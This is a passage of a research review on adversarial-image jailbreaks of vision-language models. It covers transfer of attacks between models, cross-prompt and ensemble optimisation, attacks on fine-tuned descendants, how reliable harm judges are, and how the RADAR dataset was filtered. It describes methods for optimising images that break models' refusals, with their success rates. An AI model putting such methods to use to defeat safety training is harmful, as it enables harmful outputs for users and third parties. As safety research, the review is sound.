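*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., ICLR 2025) is the most systematic study of the question. The researchers attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 new ones released with the paper. Most of the models they tested came from Prismatic, a collection of VLMs that differ in their encoder, language model or training data, so they could check which shared components, if any, help an image transfer.

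They looked for the image that minimises

L(image) = −log ∏ₙ ∏ᵥ pᵥ(responseₙ | requestₙ, image)

Here n runs over pairs of a harmful request and a helpful answer, v runs over the models under attack, and pᵥ is the probability that model v assigns to the answer. This is the common objective from the first section when there is only one model, but with several, the image has to work on all of them at once.

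The researchers measured success by the loss and by using Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, to rate how harmful and helpful the answers were. This rating is stricter than a toxicity score, because an insulting answer that gives no help should score poorly.

They first attacked 30 models one at a time, varying the starting image and the set of requests. Each image jailbroke the model it was made on, usually within 500 steps, whether or not that model's language model had safety training. None of the images transferred to another model, even one that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked model.

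Attacking several models at once is a common way to improve transfer between image classifiers, so Schaeffer and colleagues also optimised images on three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group in about as many steps as an attack on one model takes, but it failed on every model outside the group.

### How similar do the models have to be?

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer where it should be easiest, between four VLMs that started with the same CLIP encoder, Vicuna model and randomly initialised connector. The models differed only in how much extra training data they received. An image made to attack the model with the least extra data raised the harmful-and-helpful score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.

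An image made on a model after one pass through its training data also became less effective as the model was trained further on the same data. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% the researchers measured without an attack.

A small difference in training also stopped transfer completely. Some developers train in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector together with the language model, while others train both together in a single stage. An image made on a one-stage model failed on its two-stage counterpart, although both models started from identical components.

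Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how an image enters the language model is critical. LLaVA's projection shows why this is plausible. An attack on one model finds an image whose encoder output Z produces harmful text after multiplication by that model's matrix W₁. A second model with the same encoder computes the same Z but multiplies it by W₂, so its language model may receive quite different vectors. Sharing an encoder or a language model therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack transfers.

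Images did transfer when they were optimised on many models highly similar to the target. The researchers had nine variants of one VLM, and an image optimised on eight of them reached nearly the highest possible score on the ninth. The two-stage model was again the exception. The researchers acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so the result can't be used to predict which other models an image will jailbreak.

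They also suggest that images may transfer poorly because the attacker has so many to choose from. Their images had 512 by 512 pixels, which allows about 10^1,900,000 different images, compared with about 10^104 texts of the length used in GCG attacks. The optimisation can therefore easily find an image that exploits peculiarities of the attacked models, which would explain why eight models together were no harder to jailbreak than one.

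Adversarial images for classifiers also have an enormous number of possible pixel settings and often transfer, so the number of possible images cannot be the whole explanation. But the results of Qi and colleagues fit the idea that tighter limits might help. In four of their six pairs, the image with the smallest budget, 16/255, transferred best.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different outcomes. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the earlier transfer results showed an increase in toxicity, not a full jailbreak. An image that makes a model's output moderately more hostile can raise its toxicity score without making the model answer harmful requests.

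Shared components could explain much of the remaining difference. Images transferred reliably only between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, the two models with the most in common. According to the list of models in Tu and colleagues, both have the same vision encoder and use a Q-Former, while LLaVA has a different encoder and a simple linear projection. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that sharing an encoder or a language model makes no difference, because MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP share both, in nearly the same versions, along with the type of connector. They may be similar enough for partial transfer, although nobody in these studies swapped the parts one by one to find out.

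Reporting only the best image also makes transfer look stronger than it is. The main table in the Qi study has six transfer results from only three models. Each result is the best of four images, and two of the six are between the closely related pair of models. A larger and more varied group of models, tested without selecting the best image, would probably show the small average effect that Tu and colleagues found.

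Other evidence points to weak transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues note that images Bailey and colleagues optimised on two VLMs together did not transfer, and that a separate study confirmed that images from both the Bailey and Qi studies transfer poorly. They also mention one group that claimed successful transfer between open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible, only that serious efforts to find them mostly failed.

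### A 2026 result that looks like strong transfer

In January 2026, Guan and colleagues reported much stronger transfer between the same three models that Qi and colleagues used. The table shows the share of toxic continuations, again as measured by Perspective API.

| Image made on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
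| MiniGPT-4 | 54.1% | 64.2% | 61.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.7% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| LLaVA | 47.8% | 63.1% | 61.4% |

LLaVA's rate was about 61% whichever model the image was made on, including LLaVA itself. For images made on LLaVA, the rate stayed between 60.1% and 61.4% under every perturbation limit. Either images from the other models transfer perfectly to LLaVA, or something other than the images produced most of the toxicity.

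The baseline gives reason to suspect the second explanation. The no-attack figures, including the error margins, are identical to those of Qi and colleagues for all three models and all six kinds of toxicity, so Guan and colleagues probably took them from the earlier study instead of measuring them again. The two groups may also have set up LLaVA differently. Qi and colleagues used its default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Guan and colleagues write that they used "no additional system prompts", which could mean they used none at all.

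If LLaVA produces more toxic text in the newer set-up even with a benign image, the rise from 9.2% to 61% greatly exaggerates the effect of the adversarial images. A new benign-image baseline would show whether it does. Without one, the study is weak evidence against the failures Schaeffer and colleagues found.

### One image, many prompts

In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked whether one image can make a VLM give the same answer to every prompt. They altered ordinary photographs by at most 16/255 and tested them on the VLMs OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Their usual target was the word "unknown", because VLMs do not often give it as an answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's output matched the target exactly.

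The simplest version optimised the image with one prompt, and a second version used ten. The researchers then added an opponent, in a method that they call the Cross-Prompt Attack, or CroPA:

min over δᵥ, max over δₜ of L(f(xᵥ + δᵥ, xₜ + δₜ), T)

In this formula, xᵥ is the photograph, xₜ is the sequence of vectors for the prompt, f is the model, T is the target text, and L is the loss for producing that text. The change to the image, δᵥ, lowers the loss, while a change to the prompt's vectors, δₜ, raises it. The image therefore has to produce the target text even when the prompt's vectors have been changed to make that text less likely. During the test, the researchers used the altered image with ordinary prompts.

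| Method | OpenFlamingo | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 22% | 34% |
| Ten prompts | 62% | 71% |
| Ten prompts with CroPA | 74% | 86% |

An image made with one prompt failed with most others. Making the image with ten prompts helped greatly, but using more than ten added little. With 100 prompts, the plain method succeeded 60% of the time on OpenFlamingo and 69% on BLIP-2. CroPA reached 77% and 92%.

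Success also depended on the task. On OpenFlamingo, CroPA with ten prompts worked for 98% of questions written for a particular photograph but only 34% of requests for a caption. This may be because a one-word response is less natural as a caption than as an answer to a question.

This work contains no harmful queries, although Huang and colleagues list it among the studies of them. Its prompts ask models to classify photographs, caption them or answer simple questions about them. Luo and colleagues suggest that people could also alter their own photographs to stop a VLM from extracting private information.

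Harmful targets appear only in one appendix table, which tests the words "suicide", "kidnap" and "bomb". CroPA produced them in 84% to 90% of attempts. Luo and colleagues call these words "harmful instructions", but they are one-word answers to questions about a photograph and don't instruct anyone to do anything. The test is closer to Carlini and colleagues' test with toxic words, although CroPA's targets are not abusive. They were about as easy to produce as "metaphor", at 87% on OpenFlamingo, and easier than "not sure", at 55%. The results therefore give no sign that safety training made the harmful words harder to produce.

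The study still helps in comparing the other attacks, because it shows that an image's success with one prompt is weak evidence that it will work with another. This matters for the Carlini study, where each image may have had to work with only one prompt. Optimising an image over varied prompts largely solves the problem. It did for Bailey and colleagues, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that their images worked with new harmful requests on every model they attacked.

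Images that worked across prompts rarely worked on other models. CroPA images made on BLIP-2 succeeded 8% of the time on InstructBLIP, and those made on InstructBLIP succeeded 6% of the time on BLIP-2. Success rates were near zero between models with very different architectures, and also when Luo and colleagues added the changes made for one photograph to a different photograph.

### From a public model to its descendants

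Many developers fine-tune a public VLM and keep the result private, so an attacker can download the original but not the model in use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Simulated Ensemble Attack* with Alibaba's open model Qwen2-VL, which they fine-tuned on about 4,000 examples of safe responses.

How often ordinary adversarial images still worked after fine-tuning depended on which parts of the model had changed. On the original 7-billion-parameter model, the images succeeded for 85% to 99% of AdvBench requests. When the researchers fine-tuned the model but left its vision encoder alone, the same images succeeded for 41% to 71%. When they also retrained the encoder, the rate fell to 0% under every budget.

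The transferred images also lowered the share of toxic continuations on the fully fine-tuned model, from 15.1% to between 8.2% and 11.1%. Similarly, in the Qi study, the images with no limit made LLaVA slightly less toxic than the ordinary panda image did.

The attack that gives the paper its name still succeeded for at least 86.5% of requests on every safety-tuned descendant, including those with a retrained encoder. Wang and colleagues judged success by keywords, requiring an agreeable opening and no refusal phrase, so this figure does not measure how many answers were useful. Retraining the encoder defeated the ordinary images but did not stop this attack, so it is not a dependable defence.

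Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. When the researchers trained only the language model on 205,000 general-purpose examples, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 0.4% to 45.4% without any attack. A transferred image with a budget of 16/255 raised this share to 91.0% but produced the intended agreeable opening only 3.5% of the time, so whether the image transferred depends almost entirely on which of these two measures one uses.

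### Where current models stand

Published transfer tests provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026, because the commercial models in these studies are much older and the researchers rarely report full results for them.

Tu and colleagues tested GPT-4V on 200 pictures that had already misled several versions of LLaVA. It missed the main objects in 30% of cases and refused to answer in 48%. The test measured whether the model could recognise what a picture showed, and included no harmful requests. Wang and colleagues later wrote that images made on Qwen2-VL transferred poorly to OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same open family, but they gave no success rates for either.

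The 2026 black-box study by Guan and colleagues tested three models from 2023. Human judges counted 83% of InstructBLIP's responses to 100 AdvBench requests as harmful, 73% of LLaVA's and 60% of MiniGPT-4's. The attack does not use gradients, but it needs the probability that the model assigns to chosen sentences, so it cannot be applied directly to a commercial service that returns only text.

Poor transfer does not show that a model is robust. Direct attacks succeeded on every model whose weights Schaeffer and colleagues could use, whether or not it had safety training. A commercial model may resist images made on open models only because it differs from them, and it might still be vulnerable to someone who obtained its weights. Such differences do not protect models with public weights, because an attacker can optimise an image on the target itself.

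## How is harm judged, and what does filtering change?

An attack's success rate depends on the judge as well as the attack. Researchers have used word searches, toxicity classifiers, human readers and language models, and these judges disagree too often for rates from different studies to be compared. A rate also means little unless researchers report how often the same model misbehaves with an ordinary image. Huang and colleagues addressed both problems in RADAR, a dataset of adversarial images. They kept only cases where two automatic judges agreed that the response was harmless with the ordinary image and harmful with the adversarial one. This filter gives cleaner examples but removes the information needed to calculate how often the attack works.

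### Word searches and toxicity scores

Carlini and colleagues searched each output for the chosen phrase. For a toxic-word target, getting the model to produce that phrase is almost exactly the attacker's goal, so the search makes few mistakes. It is less reliable for judging whether the whole response is abusive. The researchers read some outputs from their text attacks and found fewer than ten doubtful cases. In one, Vicuna swore and then said it was joking, and in another, it added a note that the language was inappropriate. The search counted both as successes. Word searches also miss abuse that uses other words and polite instructions for a crime.

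Some researchers search for refusal phrases instead and count every response without one as harmful. This catches the polite instructions, but it also counts nonsense, changes of subject and unusually worded refusals as harmful.

Perspective API and Detoxify rate the language of a whole text, so their scores don't depend on one phrase. Qi and colleagues scored the same continuations with both, and Perspective API flagged 5 to 8 percentage points more of them for every image. Much of this gap arises because the two classifiers rate different sets of six attributes. For example, only Perspective API rates sexually explicit text. On the attribute that both call "toxicity", the gap shrinks to between 1 and 3 points.

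Neither measures whether the model did what the user asked, which explains much of the gap between Detoxify and GPT-4o in Kim and colleagues' tests on AdvBench.

Perspective API will also shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to score new outputs the way Qi and colleagues or Tu and colleagues did. Detoxify is an open classifier, so researchers can still run it themselves.

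### Human readers

People can check whether a response answers the request, which a toxicity score doesn't measure. But they need a rule for what counts as harmful, and studies use different rules. Wang, Ji and colleagues counted only answers that were relevant and useful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 human labels, counted any response that showed an intent to comply, even if the instructions would fail or the malicious code would not run. An answer that tries to comply but is useless would therefore be a failed attack under the first rule and a successful one under the second.

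People given the same instructions also disagree about which outputs are harmful. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people labelled 288 outputs and agreed on 76.0% of them. Each agreed more often with the language model GPT-5-mini (82.3% and 81.2%). If both people called about half the outputs harmful, their agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.52, far below the 0.90 that Shayegani and colleagues reported. High agreement with human labels is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy when the people disagree on about a quarter of cases.

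Reading responses by hand is also slow, which is one reason most later studies use automatic judges. In their main human test, Qi and colleagues read 400 responses for each image.

### Language models as judges

Some of these judges are classifiers fine-tuned for the task, and others are general chat models with written grading instructions. Precision and recall describe their errors. Precision is the share of responses flagged as harmful that are actually harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags.

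In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 text outputs. One of the judges, also used by Huang and colleagues, was the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the success rate for the same outputs based on each judge's verdicts.

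| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier flags too much and the chat models miss too much, so the "success rate" for the same outputs ranges from 3% to 53% depending on the judge. The chat models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so these numbers are weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. The comparison also favours the classifier, because the 596 outputs come from the set its developers used to validate it.

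Other recent checks of automated judges gave mixed results. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, a language model agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 responses. It flagged 43 responses that people considered safe and missed 3 that they considered unsafe, so nearly all its errors were false alarms. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labeled 150 of 300 responses unsafe, while human evaluation found 136. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave similar totals on about 3,150 responses in ten languages. Similar totals are weaker evidence than agreement on each response, since false alarms and misses can cancel out.

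GPT-4o mini, the other judge that Huang and colleagues used, has less reassuring results. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), it reached an F1 score of 66% on 300 human-labeled conversations, while the open model GPT-OSS-20B reached 86%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a judge needs both to be high to score well. The 66% may not carry over to RADAR, because those were long text conversations and Huang and colleagues used different instructions.

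Results still differ between newer judges. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the success rates from two judges differed by about 30% for each of two models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on individual responses and cautions against treating any single judge's success rate as the truth.

The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*. On 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful according to people, four specialised judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier was right about as few as 45% of one model's responses to unaltered harmful requests. This seems to contradict Gao, who found the same classifier 90% accurate, but the two samples differ greatly. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged. This left out most plain refusals, which are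 easy to judge, and kept the responses most likely to fool a classifier. The near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't apply to all outputs. It still matters, because flagged outputs are the ones that make up a success rate, and people rated only 1,437 of these 6,642 as harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches 78% to that count, apparently by swapping two figures.)

### Why rates from different judges cannot be ranked

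Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If a is the true share of harmful responses, the judge will on average report

t·a + f·(1 − a)

Here t is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags (its recall), and f is the share of harmless responses that it flags.

In their example, two models both give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Yet it labels 60% of the first model's responses harmful and 46% of the second's. This can happen if the judge flags 90% of harmful responses (t = 0.90) and 30% of harmless ones (f = 0.30) from the first model, but 76% (t = 0.76) and 16% (f = 0.16) from the second. The judge makes the same number of errors on both models, but more of its errors on the first are false alarms, so the first looks less safe.

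Gao's results imply an f of about 0.16 for the HarmBench classifier, so a model that never gave a harmful response would appear to fail about 16% of the time. A reader could correct for this by solving the formula for a, but only with t and f for that model and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies rarely report these values.

Using the same judge everywhere only partly solves the problem, because an attack can change the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks with meaningless text may confuse a model into producing strange responses, which judges mistake for harmful ones. Adversarial images could have a similar effect. If a model ignores the request and produces a rant, like those Wang, Ji and colleagues described, a toxicity classifier might count the attack as a success while a careful reader might count it as a failure.

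Researchers also differ in how they count repeated attempts at the same request. Qi and colleagues averaged over ten responses to each request. If they had counted a request as answered when any of the ten was harmful, a model that complied half the time would have scored about 99.9%, since 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from LLaMA-2-Chat to each unaltered request and found at least one apparently harmful response for 83% of the requests.

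### What the model does without an attack

The benign-image baseline is the rate of harmful output when the same text accompanies an ordinary picture. In the study by Qi and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 complied with 80.0% of requests about violence and crime when given an adversarial image with a budget of 16/255. It complied with 50.1% when given an ordinary picture of a panda, so the attack added about 30 percentage points. In the study by Bailey and colleagues, a LLaVA model answered 92% of harmful requests with an image altered by at most 8/255 and 4% with an ordinary image, a gain of 88 points. The two attacks' success rates differ by only 12 points, but their gains over the baseline differ by about 58.

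Subtracting the baseline also removes some of the judge's error. If a₁ is the true rate with the attack and a₀ the true rate without it, the reported difference is

(t − f)·(a₁ − a₀)

Taking the difference removes the constant share of false alarms. The result is still too small unless the judge is perfect, and the formula works only if t and f are the same with and without the attack. But the difference is much safer than the raw rate for comparing two images on one model.

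Some VLMs become less cautious when they receive any image, even a blank one, so comparing an adversarial image with text alone doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the optimised pixels. Comparing it with an ordinary image, using the same text, isolates their effect. Carlini and colleagues needed this control less, because a model is very unlikely to produce a particular insult by chance.

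A high baseline can mean that the model has weak safety training, that the judge flags too much, or that the requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found harmless requests in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, on which unattacked models appeared to fail 31% to 52% of the time. Some prompts asked about ordinary matters, such as how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Qi and colleagues' requests explicitly asked for harmful content, and people judged the answers, so weak safety training is the most likely reason for their 50.1% baseline.

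### Vision training can weaken refusals

A model with a low baseline may still be vulnerable to attack. Tu and colleagues tested this by attacking language models before and after their conversion into LLaVA models. They used Zou and colleagues' text attack on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful response.

| Language model | No attack, before | No attack, after | Text attack, before | Text attack, after |
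|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v0, 7B | 2% | 20% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna v1.5, 7B | 2% | 6% | 98% | 98% |
| Vicuna v1.5, 13B | 1% | 1% | 94% | 97% |
| LLaMA-Chat-13B | 0% | 0% | 23% | 86% |

Without an attack, LLaMA-Chat-13B refused every request both before and after vision training. Under attack, its failure rate rose from 23% before the training to 86% after it. The training made its refusals much easier to break, which a test without an attack would have missed.

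Tu and colleagues also tested whether attack text optimised on each language model worked on its LLaVA version, and vice versa. For LLaMA-Chat-13B, text optimised on the LLaVA version failed on the original every time. Text optimised on the original worked on the LLaVA version for 21% of requests, almost as often as on the original itself. The LLaVA version was therefore vulnerable to nearly all the attacks that worked on the original, and to many others. The Vicuna models differed less from their LLaVA versions. Text optimised on the LLaVA version worked on the original for 33% to 96% of requests, and text optimised on the original worked on the LLaVA version for 91% to 97%.

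They conclude that vision training generally weakens safety, and report that the attack's average success rate rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. Nearly all of that increase, and so the evidence for a large loss of resistance, comes from LLaMA-Chat-13B. The rate for the three Vicuna models rose only 2 points on average, but it had little room to rise because the attack already succeeded at least 94% of the time. The figures without an attack are more informative for these models, and they show much change only in the oldest Vicuna.

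The experiment also cannot separate the effect of images from the effect of further fine-tuning, because Tu and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison model on harmless text alone. Neither effect can explain MiniGPT-4's high baseline, because its training left Vicuna unchanged.

### How Huang and colleagues built RADAR

Many attempted attacks fail, and models also give many harmful responses without being attacked. A collection of attempted attacks therefore includes adversarial images that had no effect and ordinary images that still received harmful responses. Huang and colleagues wanted examples in which the model responded harmfully to the adversarial image but not to its ordinary counterpart.

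Huang and colleagues took their ordinary pictures from COCO, a large public collection of photographs, using its 2017 validation set of 5,000 images and its test set of 41,000. For the harmful text, they selected about 15,800 harmful responses that people had rejected when comparing responses to requests in two datasets, HH-RLHF and Harm-Data. They also used the list of 66 insults from Qi and colleagues.

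For each request from HH-RLHF and Harm-Data, a COCO image was optimised to make the model give the rejected response, using 5,000 rounds of projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 32/255. Unlike Qi and colleagues' universal image, each of these images targets a harmful answer to the request that the attacker already has. For the 66 insults, the image was optimised with no accompanying text, then tested with the insult as the user's message. That part of RADAR mostly shows how a model responds to abuse, not whether it carries out a harmful request.

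Huang and colleagues attacked two models, MiniGPT-4 and a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2. Each model received every request twice, once with the ordinary image and once with the adversarial image. Two judges assessed both responses. The HarmBench classifier gave a yes-or-no verdict on harm, and GPT-4o mini gave a score from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 meant harmless, 3 borderline, and 4 and 5 harmful. They kept a pair only if both judges found the response to the ordinary image harmless and the response to the adversarial image harmful. A borderline score for either response should therefore have excluded the pair.

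Each model has 500 training pairs and three test sets of 500 pairs, for a total of 4,000 pairs across all models. The training images came from the COCO validation set and the test images from its test set, and no harmful text appears in more than one of a model's four sets. But one test set for each model is much less varied than 500 pairs could be, because it draws on only 66 insults, each of which appears in seven or eight pairs on average.

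Huang and colleagues do not report how many pairs they tested or discarded. They write only that "quite a number of responses" were harmful with ordinary images or harmless with adversarial ones. Readers therefore cannot use the 15,800 available texts to calculate what share of the pairs survived.

### A worked example of the filter

The figures from Qi and colleagues give an idea of how much such a filter might remove. Suppose that 50.1% of responses are harmful with an ordinary image and 80.0% with an adversarial one, that the two outcomes are independent, and that the judges make no mistakes. Out of 1,000 pairs, the filter would sort them like this:

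| Response to ordinary image | Response to adversarial image | Pairs | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmful | 399 | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmful | 401 | No |
| Harmless | Harmless | 100 | No |
| Harmful | Harmless | 100 | No |

About 40% of pairs survive filtering, since (1 − 0.501) × 0.800 ≈ 0.399. The largest discarded group is requests that the model answered whichever image it was given. In the surviving pairs, the rate of harmful responses is 0% with ordinary images and 100% with adversarial ones. The filtering rule guarantees these rates, so they would be the same for a weak attack.

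The number of surviving pairs would not be enough to recover the attack's success rate. An attack that succeeded 40% of the time on a model with a baseline of zero would also leave 40% of pairs. Huang and colleagues would have to publish the pre-filtering rates for both kinds of image.

The independence assumption probably overestimates the surviving share, because both responses answer the same request. A model that readily answers a request when it comes with one image is likely to answer it with the other, so more pairs have two harmful responses. With the same two overall rates, the surviving share could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, and this overlap pushes it below 40%.

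Overlap also changes which requests the filter keeps. Suppose half the requests are easy and get harmful responses 90% of the time with an ordinary image and 95% with an adversarial one. For the other half, the rates are 10% and 65%. The overall rates are again about 50% and 80%. The filter keeps 9.5% of the easy pairs (0.10 × 0.95) and 58.5% of the others (0.90 × 0.65), so the second group goes from half of the original requests to 86% of the filtered data. The filtered data therefore over-represents requests on which the attack made a large difference.

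If the models sample their responses at random, filtering also keeps some pairs because the model happened to refuse with the ordinary image and comply with the adversarial one. In the same example, a second run on the surviving pairs would give harmful responses about 21% of the time with ordinary images and 69% with adversarial ones, instead of 0% and 100%.

### Judges' errors in the filtered data

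The judges also make mistakes. If the HarmBench classifier alone had filtered the 1,000 pairs in the table, with the error rates from Gao's test, about 4% of the kept responses labeled harmful would be harmless, and about 3% of those labeled harmless would be harmful. Roughly 7% of the kept pairs would have at least one wrong label.

A second judge should lower that share but also discard more good pairs. How much it helps depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Huang and colleagues report no comparison of their two judges with human labels, so RADAR's error rate is unknown.

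### What filtered pairs are useful for

The filter has clear advantages for testing a detector, which has to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. Both examples in a pair use the same request and the same underlying photograph, so a detector cannot succeed by recognising dangerous topics or unusual pictures. The researchers also don't have to decide whether an altered image that failed to change the model's behaviour counts as an attack.

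The cases that filtering discards would still occur in real use. A detector might miss an altered image that fails once and succeeds on the next attempt, or raise a false alarm when an ordinary image accompanies a request that the model answers harmfully anyway. RADAR's filter excludes both cases. If a detector partly responds to signs that the model is about to comply, rather than to the altered pixels, it will look more accurate on RADAR than it would on unfiltered images.

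## How do the studies differ in scale, openness and filtering?

RADAR contains far more adversarial images than the studies Huang and colleagues compared it with, so the main claim of their comparison holds. But the counts in their table cover different things for different studies, and some of the labels are wrong. Other public collections are larger than RADAR, though most of their images contain written words or generated pictures instead of optimised pixels.

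### The original comparison

Huang and colleagues set RADAR beside six other studies. Earlier sections covered five of them. In the sixth, *Jailguard* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues presented a detector for attacks on language models and VLMs, along with a dataset for testing it. (This is a different group from the one behind *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*.)

| Study | Scale | Harm type | Open source | Data filtering |
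|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 | Harmful queries | Yes | No |
| Tu and colleagues | 3 | Toxic words | Yes | No |
| Carlini and colleagues | Not reported | Toxic words | No | No |
| Qi and colleagues | 3 | Toxic words | Yes | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Not reported | Harmful queries | No | No |
| Shayegani and colleagues | 8 | Toxic words | No | No |
| RADAR | 4,000 | Both | Yes | Yes |

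Huang and colleagues cite two versions of the Zhang study, JailGuard and "A mutation-based method for multi-modal jailbreaking attack detection". Seven of the eight people who wrote the earlier version also wrote the later one, and both detect attacks by altering an input several times and comparing the model's responses. The table has one row for both versions, so it doesn't count any data twice.

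### Three images or 32,226 samples?

Huang and colleagues give the study by Qi and colleagues a "scale" of 3 but do not define the term. The 3 could be the number of models or the number of perturbation budgets, but it leaves out most of the study. Qi and colleagues made four images for each of three models, or 12 in all, and used 66 target sentences, 40 harmful instructions, 1,225 sentence beginnings and 1,000 provocative prompts.

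In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) say the same study has 32,226 samples, more than 10,000 times as many. They don't explain this number, which may count prompts, responses or both, and it isn't a good guide to what Qi and colleagues made. *PHANTOM* also describes 40 categories of behaviour, but the study has 40 instructions in four categories.

The 3 for Tu and colleagues probably refers to the three models on which they made their toxicity images. It leaves out the images they optimised on a CLIP encoder to make VLMs misdescribe pictures. There must have been many of these, because they tested GPT-4V on 200 that had already misled LLaVA.

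Shayegani and colleagues made eight images for each of eight scenarios, so the 8 in the table could be the number of scenarios or the number of images per scenario. The total is 64 images, or 128 if they made a separate set for each of the two models. They ran 6,400 queries with these images. They also made at least nine images to test attacks in which a third party plants content in an honest user's chat, and four more with hidden commands.

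The 200 for Zhang and colleagues is the number of attack inputs, each an image paired with a text. They made these on MiniGPT-4 with an existing method they call "Visual Adversarial Example", apparently the one by Qi and colleagues. Each image this method produces can work with many requests, so the 200 inputs could contain 200 different images or just a few. Of the full dataset's 11,000 items, 10,000 are text only. The other 1,000 are these 200 inputs, 200 inputs with harmful words written into the picture, and 600 harmless ones.

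The two missing entries are justified. Shayegani and colleagues also describe the size of the Carlini data as unknown. Luo and colleagues took their photographs from COCO's validation set and don't state how many they used, though they list more than 300 of their text prompts in an appendix.

### How large is RADAR?

RADAR's 4,000 pairs contain 8,000 responses, only a quarter more than the 6,400 that Shayegani and colleagues collected in their main experiment. Qi and colleagues collected more than either. They tested MiniGPT-4 with an ordinary image and four adversarial ones. If each of their three repetitions covered all 1,225 sentence beginnings, they collected 18,375 continuations from that model alone.

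If each pair in RADAR has its own adversarial image, RADAR has 4,000 optimised images, compared with 12 in the Qi study. Huang and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds of optimisation on each image, or 20 million rounds for the pairs they kept. At the same rate, the 12 images in the Qi study would have taken 60,000 rounds.

The harmful texts are less varied than the images. Of each model's 2,000 pairs, 500 take their text from a set of 66 insults, so there are at most 1,566 different harmful texts per model.

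This repetition affects how precisely RADAR can measure a detector. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the 500 adversarial images in one test set. If the images are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. If all images optimised on the same insult behaved alike, there would in effect be only 66 independent cases, and the margin would grow to nearly 10 points. The true margin for the insult set is probably between these values, since the underlying photographs differ.

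Some questions can be answered with few images. Qi and colleagues tested whether one image could make a model obey many requests, so they needed many requests but few images. A test of a detector needs many different images, because a detector that has learned to recognise one pattern of pixels may miss others. A study of transfer needs many models. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked and tested more than 40, and all the studies in the table except Tu and colleagues' used far fewer.

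### Two labels that may have changed places

The harm labels are wrong for two of the studies. Luo and colleagues asked models harmless questions, while Shayegani and colleagues tested harmful requests without setting any target words.

The two studies are in adjacent rows of the table, so Huang and colleagues may have swapped the entries. Swapping them back would correct the label for Shayegani and colleagues. It would improve the label for Luo and colleagues but not fully correct it, because most of their targets are not toxic. The attack succeeded in 79% of attempts with one non-toxic target, "I need a new phone".

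The table also labels Qi and colleagues by what they optimised for ("toxic words") but Zhang and colleagues by what they tested ("harmful queries"), although both apparently used the same kind of image. Qi and colleagues optimised their images on toxic sentences, then tested them on harmful queries, among other prompts. One column cannot show both the optimisation target and the test, and the link between them is the main finding of the Qi study.

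"Both" is a reasonable label for RADAR, since Huang and colleagues used harmful answers as well as insults as targets.

### What counts as open?

A study can release its code, images, texts or the models' responses. Other researchers can use the code to make new images if they have the computing power, the images to test a defence without repeating the optimisation, and the responses to check the judge's decisions. The table uses a single yes or no to cover all of these.

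The entry for Luo and colleagues is "no", but "code and prompts" would be more accurate, because their abstract links to a public code repository and their appendix contains the prompts. Their photographs come from a public dataset, so other researchers can repeat the attack, though not necessarily on the same photographs.

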